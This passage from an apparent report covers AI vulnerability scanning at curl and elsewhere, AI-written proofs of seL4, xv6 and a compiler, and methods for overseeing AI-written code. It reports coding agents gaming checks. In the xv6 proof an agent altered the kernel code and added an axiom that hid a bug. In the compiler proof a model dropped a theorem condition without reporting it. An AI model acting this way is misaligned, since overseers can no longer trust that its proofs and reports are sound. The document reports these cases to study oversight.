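In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still well inside the disclosure window. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Second, Anthropic thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Third, the maintainers had too much work, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

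The first reason explains less now, because the window for everything reported by 22 May had closed by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those first 1,596 reports, only 39 per cent of the reports would have been patched by then, more than five months after 22 May. Some reports may since have been removed from the count, because Anthropic later found that many of its findings were duplicates of each other.

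Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. In May, that average could include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it probably left out those that take longest to patch. It also measures elapsed time, not hours of work.

Organisations that pay people to maintain their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says customers of its scanning product patched over 2,100 in three weeks. TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching. If these are credits for using its models, they will not directly pay for a maintainer's time.

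The security firm VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September. The ledger probably lags behind the true number, because VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of those vulnerabilities. Even with 629 patches, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

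### Real bugs, overstated severity

The outside firms confirmed 91 per cent of the findings they had reviewed by May and 94 per cent of those reviewed by November. Echo, a software supply-chain company, warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic prioritises serious findings, so the unreviewed ones may be less reliable.

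According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding still counts as a true positive in this rate even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code.

The model was worse at judging severity. Echo compared the model's ratings with those of independent scorers and maintainers for 27 published vulnerabilities. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It rated eight of the 27 critical, and only one kept that rating. The model described one flaw in a program called Temporal as letting an attacker take control of other customers' workflows. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

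A sample of 27 is small, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in a larger one. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them. A maintainer who worked through reports in the model's order would spend time on some less serious flaws first.

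### Machine-written reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg (2025), who leads the curl project, wrote in a December email that six security reports had arrived that week. Two were clearly AI-written nonsense and one was a real problem, and he had spent "many" hours investigating. A month later, he wrote that seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

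Curl stopped paying for security reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project had concluded that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for handling them, to GitHub, but moved them back within a month because the switch had been a mistake, according to *curl security moves again* (2026).

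Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the payments ended. Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the nonsense reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the harder problem was now the high volume of good ones. Recent reports had all involved AI and often ran to hundreds of lines, though many included a working demonstration of the flaw, which reporters used to find difficult to produce.

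The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. In September they received a report of a serious flaw from an Anthropic employee who had used the company's new OSS Scanner. They confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it. From 26 October they asked people to report minor flaws publicly so that others could help, although this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

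On 5 November the OSS Scanner, which projects can ask to join, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91 per cent), the same rate that the outside firms reported in May, but only 11 per cent of the cases were vulnerabilities. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether bugs that aren't vulnerabilities count as correct findings. VulnCheck had used curl's early rejections to question Anthropic's rate, but most of the rejected reports described real bugs.

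### Where the human hours fall

Anthropic does not report the hours that people spend at each stage, so the table uses estimates. These are 4 hours for a reviewer to reproduce a flaw, judge it and write it up, 11 hours for a repair, and 3 hours for the advisory and release. The repair estimate is the midpoint of the 5 to 17 hours that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory recorded for defects found in testing.

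| Step | Done by 2 November | Hours spent | Still waiting | Hours to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 6,376 | 25,500 | 31,590 | 126,000 |
| Repair | 629 | 6,900 | about 5,400 | 59,000 |
| Release | 629 | 1,900 | about 5,400 | 16,000 |

On these assumptions, triage has taken about three quarters of the hours so far. It would still take the largest share if it averaged anything over about an hour and a half per finding. The repair and release backlogs include only confirmed findings, but some of those are duplicates or bugs that nobody will fix. The triage backlog includes findings sent straight to maintainers, who may have already assessed them.

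Repair would take more work than triage if the projects tried to fix everything. If half of the unreviewed candidates are real, repairing them would add about 174,000 hours, and completing every step would take over 200 person-years. At curl, 45 reports needed triage and 41 needed some kind of fix, so repair took more work than triage if the average fix took more than about 10% longer than the average assessment. The scanner had suggested patches for many of the reports, but a person still had to write most of the fixes.

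A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, so its count leaves out the work companies do to test and install the new version.

### What a confirmed finding costs

Finding a vulnerability worth acting on with AI still costs a few thousand dollars, according to Help Net Security. Four hours of triage at the daily rates of Monero's auditors would add $800 to $1,500. OSTIF's human audits in 2025 cost about $12,000 per finding, and the 2022 curl audit cost about $39,000 per flaw the developers accepted as a vulnerability. AI auditing therefore looks several times cheaper, but neither the discovery nor the triage figure includes repair, and the AI and human audits found different kinds of flaws.

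*30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from the security company Tenable, reports that one engineer ran the company's system 71 times on 37 repositories in June, at a cost of $41,718 in model use. The median run cost about $47, but the most expensive cost over $9,000. Tenable does not say how many flaws the runs found, so the cost per finding cannot be calculated.

At Ganssle's $200,000 per person-year, the engineer's month would cost about $16,700, so the model cost two and a half times as much as the person. Tenable still considers senior staff the main limit, because they are hard to hire. Someone who knows the target software well has to describe what an attacker might want from it and then judge the model's findings. Without a good description, the model produced findings that were confident and plausible but wrong. Tenable claims that the system lets one senior researcher do the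 work of five, but it gives no hours to support this.

AI auditing also shifts work from auditors to maintainers. The curl audit took the auditors 190 hours for each accepted vulnerability. With the scanner, curl's volunteers and staff had to assess nine reports for each vulnerability. At four hours per report, that would take 36 hours, far less than the auditors spent.

### How many flaws remain

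DARPA could calculate a detection rate because it had planted the flaws. Anthropic scanned projects with an unknown number of flaws, so even a high count of discoveries does not show how many remain. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, but this was only a projection of how many existing candidates reviewers would confirm.

Tenable found that each new pass over the same code turned up about half as many new issues as the pass before. It concluded that three passes find nearly seven eighths of all the flaws if the first finds half. The halving supports only the weaker claim that three passes find seven eighths of what the system would ever find, because the model could miss some kinds of flaw on every pass. Tenable admits that it doesn't know whether it has found most of the real bugs.

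Curl's record also suggests caution. A scan with Mythos Preview in the spring found one vulnerability, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. The release of 14 October fixed 22, though newer code may have introduced some of them. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than the 71 that people reported in the six years after its first audit. Two audits, years of fuzzing and many human readers had missed these flaws, except for any that came from recent changes.

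Duplicates might eventually help estimate how many flaws remain, as Lucent's researchers hoped to do with the overlap between reviewers. VulnCheck counts 1,670 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's ledger. If separate scans kept finding the same flaws, few would be left for those models to find. Anthropic would need to publish which scan found each flaw. Finding the flaws that all of its models miss would still require a different search method.

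## AI-written proofs of software, 2025 to 2026

At curl, people had to assess 45 AI-written reports to find five vulnerabilities, because there was no other way to identify the ones that mattered. Proofs need much less of this triage because a proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow. A model can therefore be wrong many times without wasting anyone's time, and nobody has to read the final proof.

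If a model tried to prove Bentley's original binary search correct, every attempt would fail at the line that overflows. Once the line is corrected, the model may still fail twenty times before it finds steps that work, but these failures use only machine time.

A proof assistant checks only that the steps prove the statement in the file. A model can get a worthless proof accepted by weakening the statement or by adding an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system that blocks new axioms and unfinished proofs, and checks that the model has not altered or dropped any theorem. These checks are easy to automate, but deciding whether the theorem was the right one to prove is much harder.

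### Proving existing theorems again

The seL4 kernel is a convenient test of AI-written proofs because experts have already stated and proved theorems about it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that swapping two capabilities between threads never leaves a reference to something that no longer exists. The human proof takes three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the theorem, misusing a proof command specific to seL4 and citing lemmas that do not exist.

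The researchers' system uses a small model trained on seL4's proofs to suggest one step at a time. Isabelle runs each step, other tools discard any result for which they find a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising point. With its best model, the system proved 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. They trained it on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps, with explanations of what each step did, and left out the test theorems. The model writes a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle, and it proved 51.7 per cent of 660 theorems.

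Kan and colleagues tested an ordinary coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 with no special training, on Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. When an attempt failed, the system returned the error and let the model try again, up to 30 times.

| System | Theorems | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in an earlier study | 340 from seL4 | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 from seL4 | 52% |
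| He and colleagues | Another seL4 benchmark | up to 78% |
| Kan and colleagues | 4,257 from Iris | 100% |

The rows use different theorems, so they don't measure progress on one scale. The models may also have seen the original proofs in training, since both projects are public. Kan and colleagues cut off network access and report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differed from the originals. Their system also proved all 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean, another proof assistant, though human proofs of similar lemmas existed in a different language.

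In all these tests, people had already done much of the work by dividing a large result into lemmas small enough to prove. Smaller lemmas are easier even for a strong model. The 72 Lean lemmas correspond to 49 larger ones in the original version of Iris, and the model proved 90 per cent of the smaller lemmas on its first attempt and 76 per cent of the larger ones.

### What would seL4's proofs cost?

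Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimated the model fees for proving all of seL4 at $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They counted about 70,000 proof goals in the project, or 140,000 including every version in its history, and multiplied each count by $12.60, the average cost per problem of running a system called AxProverBase on other benchmarks.

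Nobody has measured the $12.60 price on seL4. AxProverBase solved only 54 per cent of the problems in a benchmark of university competition mathematics. The Aleph prover solved over 99 per cent of them, but at an average of $68 each, which would raise the seL4 estimate to between $4.8 million and $9.5 million. But He and colleagues count only about 20,000 theorems and lemmas in seL4, which would cost about $250,000 at $12.60 each. The cost also depends on how the system works. Xu and colleagues built one that cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's on the problems that both could solve.

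The 11 person-years spent on seL4's refinement proofs would cost $2.2 million at Ganssle's rate, but those years included working out what to prove. The estimate of model fees covers only the proving, once somebody has stated every goal.

### The proof of xv6

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, which M. Frans Kaashoek of MIT helped to write. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report a machine-checked proof of the whole kernel, which they and a set of Claude Code agents produced in 102 days. It has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The agents wrote about 1.27 million of those lines, and other tools generated the rest.

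The proof covers the machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the RISC-V standards body's formal model of the processor and added models of shared memory, the disk, the console and power failures. In their model, eight processor cores run at once, and an interrupt or a power cut can come at almost any moment.

The proof uses ownership because there are too many possible orders of events to examine one by one. Suppose several cores increment a shared counter, `count`, which a lock protects. While the lock is free, the right to use `count` belongs to the lock. A core that acquires the lock receives that right and must give it back on release. The proof of `count++` can therefore treat its three machine instructions (load, add and store) as if nothing else were running. A general theorem shows that separate proofs following these rules together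 cover every possible order.

### What the theorem covers

If a user types `echo hello world`, the theorem allows the console to print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, including some joined together, and files that must survive a restart. It guarantees that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that a power cut cannot leave the file system inconsistent. A user can still overwrite the command shell with `echo xx > /sh`. After that, the theorem allows any output, though the kernel's guarantees still hold.

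The theorem does not require the system to make progress, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it prints something. The theorem also does not rule out secret data leaking from one program to another. The proof's memory model allows less reordering than the RISC-V standard, so the result may not hold on some real chips.

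They ran 77 test programs to compare their model with a real circuit board, a simulated chip and the emulator, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their disk model completed requests in order while the emulator's disk sometimes did not, so they changed the model and repaired the proofs. Other discrepancies could remain.

To understand exactly what the theorem means, someone would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions as well as the published processor model. At 200 lines an hour, the definitions would take about 23 hours to read, compared with 33 for the kernel itself. About 3,000 lines of the definitions describe memory and devices, and another kernel for the same machine could reuse them. Reading everything the agents wrote would take over three person-years.

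### Bugs

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 (ten in the kernel and one in its `grep` program), one in the processor model, and one in a tool that translates that model. One kernel bug was an overflow, like the one in Bentley's binary search. xv6 counts the names each file has, and with enough names the count wrapped around to a negative number. Deleting one of those names then crashed the kernel.

Developers had missed another bug because they tested xv6 only on an emulator. The start-up code failed to switch on a processor feature that is off by default under the RISC-V standard but on in the emulator.

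The hardest bug to spot was probably a race between two processes. A process deleting a file marked the file's entry on the disk as free, then briefly held no lock before finishing. If a second process reused the entry for its own file in that gap and then deleted that file, the entry was lost until the next restart. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were not confident in their repair and put it into the public version only after proving the kernel correct with it.

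### What the two authors did

Claude Code wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and many of its central concepts. In the file system, for example, the agents wrote specifications in terms of individual disk blocks, which became too complicated to finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had them define files, directories and a directory tree first, and the agents completed the proofs.

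Several times, agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a result. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each, because the researchers did not fully understand the problem until they had seen an agent fail. They also asked agents to review each other's designs, which settled one problem in a few hours after an agent working alone had spent two days on it.

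Some of the failures would have produced a misleading proof. While trying to prove a function that allocates entries on the disk, an agent changed xv6's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. The theorem about power failures was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The assumption was in a design document, but in a long list of details that the authors had not read in full. They discovered the problem only later, when they asked an agent to file away the finished projects.

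### Money and hours

The paper reports a cost of less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus an unstated amount for rented cloud machines. Because a subscription has a fixed price, the $3,000 is a poor measure of how much computing the project used. The agents read about 174 billion tokens (fragments of text), nearly all of which the service had stored from earlier requests. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, the stored text alone would have cost about $86,000.

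The paper does not report how many hours the authors worked. Claude ran for 2,153 hours. The surviving records, which lack about 9 per cent of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts from the two authors. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the results, the authors spent about 0.25 person-years. If both worked full time on the project for all 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years, which would cost $112,000 at Ganssle's rate. Either way, their time probably cost far more than the subscriptions.

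Writing xv6 would have taken roughly 0.7 to 1.3 person-years at Ganssle's $20 to $40 per line. On these rough assumptions, the ratio of checking to writing is between 0.2 and 0.8 when only people's time is counted. Including $86,000 for the model could raise it to about 1.5. For seL4, the ratio was 9 or 10.

### Comparison with seL4

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of both |
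| Lowest level in the main proof | C, with a separate check of the compiled code | Machine code, including start-up |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts inside the kernel | Checked for at a few points | Possible at almost any instruction |
| Main statement | Specification of what each request to the kernel does | Kernel safety, plus console output for certain commands |
| Confidentiality | Proved, except for timing leaks | Not covered |
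| People's effort | About 20 person-years | Perhaps 0.25 to 0.56 |

The xv6 proof covers hardware in more detail than the seL4 proof and includes a file system, which seL4 leaves to ordinary programs. seL4's specification is a better basis for other software because people wrote it as a full description of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also wrote specifications for xv6's system calls, but they checked these less carefully and relied on the final theorem to expose mistakes.

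The seL4 team also spent 9 of its 20 person-years on reusable tools and libraries, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from the published processor model and from Iris, which its developers had refined for over a decade. Their plan for the file system followed earlier proofs, one of which they had helped to write. A better comparison is therefore the seL4 team's forecast of 6 person-years for a second kernel of the same kind. The xv6 proof took less than a tenth of that human effort.

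Nobody tested two similar experts with the same tools but without AI, so the models' share of the saving is uncertain. It was probably large, because two people could not have written 12,000 lines of proof a day by themselves.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a smaller project, which adapted an existing proof. The compiler, CertiCoq, compiles programs written in Rocq. One of its stages gives a name to every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes "let a be g(x), then compute f(a)". The theorem for this stage is that if the original program finishes with some value, the translated program finishes with a matching one.

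Human experts had taken several months to prove a similar stage. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, first tried to complete a partial proof that one of those experts had abandoned, and got stuck. Paraskevopoulou then told it to start again and follow the human proof of the similar stage. It produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, while she gave guidance and fixed two commands near the end. She was also doing other work and did not record her hours, so the 96 hours do not measure human effort.

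Unlike the older proof, the new one does not cover programs that never finish. The model found a counterexample showing that the old method failed for these programs. It had also removed a condition from the theorem to get past the difficulty, without reporting the change. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when she reached the final theorem, which needed the missing condition.

### Will verification become common?

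Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in a December 2025 blog post that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software development. He argued that models would make proofs much cheaper, and that teams would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves. It would not matter if a model made up steps in a proof, he argued, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps. He expected the industry's habits to delay this change more than the technology would.

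The proofs of xv6 and the compiler support Kleppmann's claim about cost, at least for experts who direct the work closely, but they also support the objection that specifications need human judgement. Kleppmann accepted that the difficulty would move to defining what to prove, but he thought that writing a specification was far easier than writing a proof by hand. It does take far fewer hours, but a proof assistant will not catch a mistake in a specification. In the experiment on code review, a program let employees buy a negative number of holidays. If its specification had said only that the charge equals the number of days times the price, the flawed program could have passed.

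Proofs must also be updated when the code changes. For seL4, adding reply capabilities took about 12 person-months of proof work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most of these changes only moved code to different addresses. The longest update took 12.2 hours because the code had a new check and the specification had to change too. Rechecking the whole proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, which would be awkward for a team that merges changes all day.

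The strongest objection is that few programs have clear specifications. People had agreed for decades on what a Unix system or a compiler should do. An online shop changes its discounts every week, and its owners may learn what they want only by trying it on customers. The shop's developers could still prove narrower properties, such as that one customer can never see another's address. This would be closer to the lightweight methods at Amazon than to the proof of seL4, and would be the more plausible way for verification to spread.

 

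### Heiser's doubt about automatic tools

Heiser's 2025 remark about the poor chances of automatic tools concerned solvers, not AI systems that write proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that earlier projects using solvers had to restrict the kernel's design, for instance by ruling out interrupts during requests. In the xv6 project, models wrote detailed steps for a proof assistant, as people did for seL4. The result therefore does not contradict Heiser, but it weakens a conclusion readers might have drawn from his remark, that a kernel of this size needs people to write its proof.

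The xv6 proof also supports his complaint about counting lines of proof. It has about 240 lines for each line of code, compared with 19 for seL4, but an agent later moved it to Lean and halved its length. xv6 is smaller than seL4, and proofs may grow far faster than code, so the xv6 proof is a poor guide to the cost of verifying a much larger program.

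## Ways of overseeing large volumes of AI-written code

Most companies that use coding agents won't soon have proofs that their software is correct, so they have to decide how to spend a limited number of checking hours. If agents merge 100,000 new lines a month into a company's code, reading everything once at 300 lines an hour takes 333 hours. Someone who reads carefully for 90 minutes a day can do 30 hours in 20 working days, so the company needs about 11 readers. Fagan's schedule allowed four hours a day, which would cut that to about four readers. But his full inspections, with preparation and meetings, would take about 5,900 person-hours a month, or 37 people working full time.

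Proof takes far more human effort. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on the refinement proofs for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving one month's output of 100,000 lines would take about 126 person-years, if effort grew only in proportion to size. Even at the rate of the AI-assisted xv6 proof, it would take roughly 4 to 8 person-years of human effort.

With any much cheaper method, people don't read most of the code. To compare the options, suppose the code arrives as 500 changes of 200 lines each.

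### Reading only the risky changes

Meta scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident in its live services. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The company with 500 changes would then read 50 of them in 33 hours, about as much as one person reads in a month. If 5 of the 500 would cause an incident, 3 would be among the 50, but readers would still have to notice the problems in them. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, only 59 per cent of reviewers found a planted vulnerability even with a warning. At that rate, the company would catch about 2 of the 5.

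Meta's system, RADAR, also merges low-risk changes without waiting for a person. Most AI-written changes must score among the safest 20 per cent to qualify, or the safest 50 per cent for types of task with a good record. A language model then reads the change and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Code that affects financial reporting always goes to a person. Approved changes merge after a delay, so that people can still object.

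RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, so these figures mostly confirm that such changes usually are safe. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

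A company without Meta's data has to use judgement to decide which changes need closer review. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would send any change to payments, access rights or database structure to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the change. That rule is sensible but hard to apply. In the LeadDev survey, 68 per cent of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention. A change's size is also a poor guide to its risk, since the fault in Bentley's binary search was on one short line.

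### Reading a random sample

Nobody learns what a risk score missed if nobody reads the changes it let through. Random sampling avoids this problem. Suppose a share q of changes contain a serious flaw, and a reader who looks at a flawed change notices the flaw with probability d. A change drawn at random then exposes a flaw with probability qd. The chance that n such changes expose nothing is (1 − qd)ⁿ, so

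chance of catching at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

The table applies this to a sample of 50 of the 500 changes, which takes 33 hours to read.

| Flawed changes in the month | Reader notices every flaw | Reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 99% | 92% |
| 5 (1%) | 39% | 22% |
| 1 (0.2%) | 10% | 5% |

Reading a sample of changes reliably reveals common flaws but will probably miss a rare one. For a 95 per cent chance of catching a flaw that is in 1 per cent of changes, even a reader who never misses a flaw would have to read about 300 changes, well over half the month's code. If readers find no flaws in a sample of 50, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 6 per cent of all changes are flawed if the readers notice every flaw, or fewer than about 12 per cent if they notice half.

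Finding flaws in the sample doesn't fix the flaws outside it. If 50 changes are flawed, readers see about 5 of them and the other 45 stay in the program. The sample is more useful as a measurement, because it can show whether the code is getting worse and prompt a search for similar faults, as each error did in the Shuttle group. Including some changes that a risk score has passed also tests the score. The company would need an estimate of d, which it could get by planting known flaws in a few changes, as DARPA did in its contest.

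### Keeping the critical core small

Another approach is to design the software so that most flaws cannot do serious harm. seL4 does this by keeping drivers outside its kernel. If a company's critical code comes to 5,000 lines that seldom change, two people can each read all of it in about 17 hours. A full proof at seL4's rate would take about 6 person-years, and most of that work would not need repeating every month. A simple program can check which files a change touches and flag any change to the critical code for a person to review.

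Isolation stops a faulty part of a program from exceeding its permissions, but not from misusing the permissions it has. In the holiday program that accepted negative purchases, the faulty code was supposed to update balances, so isolating it would not have prevented the error. Isolation therefore works better for protecting encryption keys and access rights than for enforcing business rules, which are spread through most programs. Separating the critical code in an old program can also be a large project.

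### Reviewing specifications and tests

People could read what the code is supposed to do and leave the code itself to machines. Reading ordinary tests would still take a long time. Amazon's ShardStore had about 44 lines of tests for every 100 lines of code. At that ratio, the company's 100,000 lines of code would have 44,000 lines of tests, which would take nearly 150 hours to read. ShardStore's reference models were only about 1 per cent as long as its code, so equivalent models for the company's code would take three to four hours to read.

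Tests are also weak evidence if a model wrote them after seeing the code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that when models wrote tests after faulty code, they often copied the faults into the tests. Those tests had a fault detection rate of 14 per cent, significantly lower than that of tests the models wrote independently.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java function that compares two pieces of text. The faulty version used a built-in comparison that can treat identical texts as different. A test generated from that version required the answer "false", while one generated from the correct version required "true". A reviewer who saw only that all the tests passed would have missed the bug. The share of the code that the tests run, a common measure of quality, doesn't help much either. It was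 linked to finding bugs when models worked from correct code, but this link did not appear when the code was faulty.

Models should therefore write tests from a description of the intended behaviour, preferably before any code exists. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that doing this with five models improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable, and concluded that people still had to check the tests' expected results. This is a good use of a reader's time because expected results are usually much shorter than the code that produces them.

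### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Many companies now have AI agents review the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from public projects. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it, then asked an agent to review that change without telling it about the bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found later. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7 per cent.

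A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. At 500 changes a month, that is about $1,500. The 333 hours of human reading would cost about $33,000 at Ganssle's figure of $200,000 per person-year.

The true detection rate is probably lower than 71.9 per cent, because the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. The models may also have seen some of these public projects, including the later fixes, in training. On 800 bugs from two very large private repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5 per cent (probably percentage points). The change itself revealed 23 per cent of the private bugs, compared with 46 per cent of the public ones, but the researchers estimate that this explains only a fifth of the drop.

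Across six leading models, review agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 per cent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent. They seldom ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was meant to do. This problem is more serious when an agent also wrote the description, since it can describe the intended behaviour with complete confidence.

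Detection also fell as changes got larger or mixed several kinds of work, so the company should ask its agents for small, separate changes. Tidier code may also reduce the cost of checking. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) found that reviewing and fixing changes used 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens for each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality. However, Borg works for the company that sells the scale, and the effect largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for file size.

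### Triage and false alarms

Someone also has to assess the AI reviewer's findings. Opus 5 made about six per change, which would be over 3,000 a month for the company. Developers at Tencent took about ten minutes to judge a static analysis warning, or three minutes when a model explained it. The table uses both times and treats six findings per change as an upper limit.

| Findings read per change | Share of known bugs among them | Hours a month at 10 minutes each | At 3 minutes each |
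|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 83 | 25 |
| 3 | 63% | 250 | 75 |
| 5 | 72% | 417 | 125 |

Triaging five findings per change at ten minutes each would take longer than reading all the code. These changes all contained a bug, so ordinary changes may produce fewer findings, but triage takes enough time that the $2.97 is a small part of the cost of an AI review.

Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and figures from other sources vary widely. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a ByteDance system whose comments were right 75 per cent of the time. They also cite an Ericsson system for which developers rated 96 per cent of 206 findings correct, but thought only 69 per cent of those important enough to fix.

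Asking AI reviewers to be more thorough can produce more false alarms. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to find every issue could bury the real ones among spurious findings. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), detailed instructions may lead models to report errors in correct code. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, however, asking for more findings and ranking them by severity improved most models' scores at little extra cost. Those scores only reward finding the known bug, so they would not show any increase in false alarms.

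The company could avoid triage by letting the reviewer edit the code, but the reviewer could then break working code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final version.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
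|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but this pairing solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone and cost about twice as much, at $0.44 per problem.

### Do models miss the same flaws?

A reviewer is most useful when it notices what the writer overlooked. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 150 errors planted in 30 Korean programs, tutorials and talk scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

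Different models found different errors, but they also missed many of the same ones. In the mixed pair, one review found 56 of the 150 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common. If the reviews had been independent, about 24 would have been in common. Both reviews missed 65 errors.

The gain may also have come from using a stronger reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. Song's experiment was small, with a single author, and nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors. Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three from one model.

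Programs that fail in different ways can also share a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a problem for which 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same faulty approach. On this evidence, a company should choose the best reviewer it can get before considering whether that reviewer differs from the writer. It should not multiply the miss rates of several AI reviewers as though each reviewer missed bugs independently.

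### Should people still read the code?

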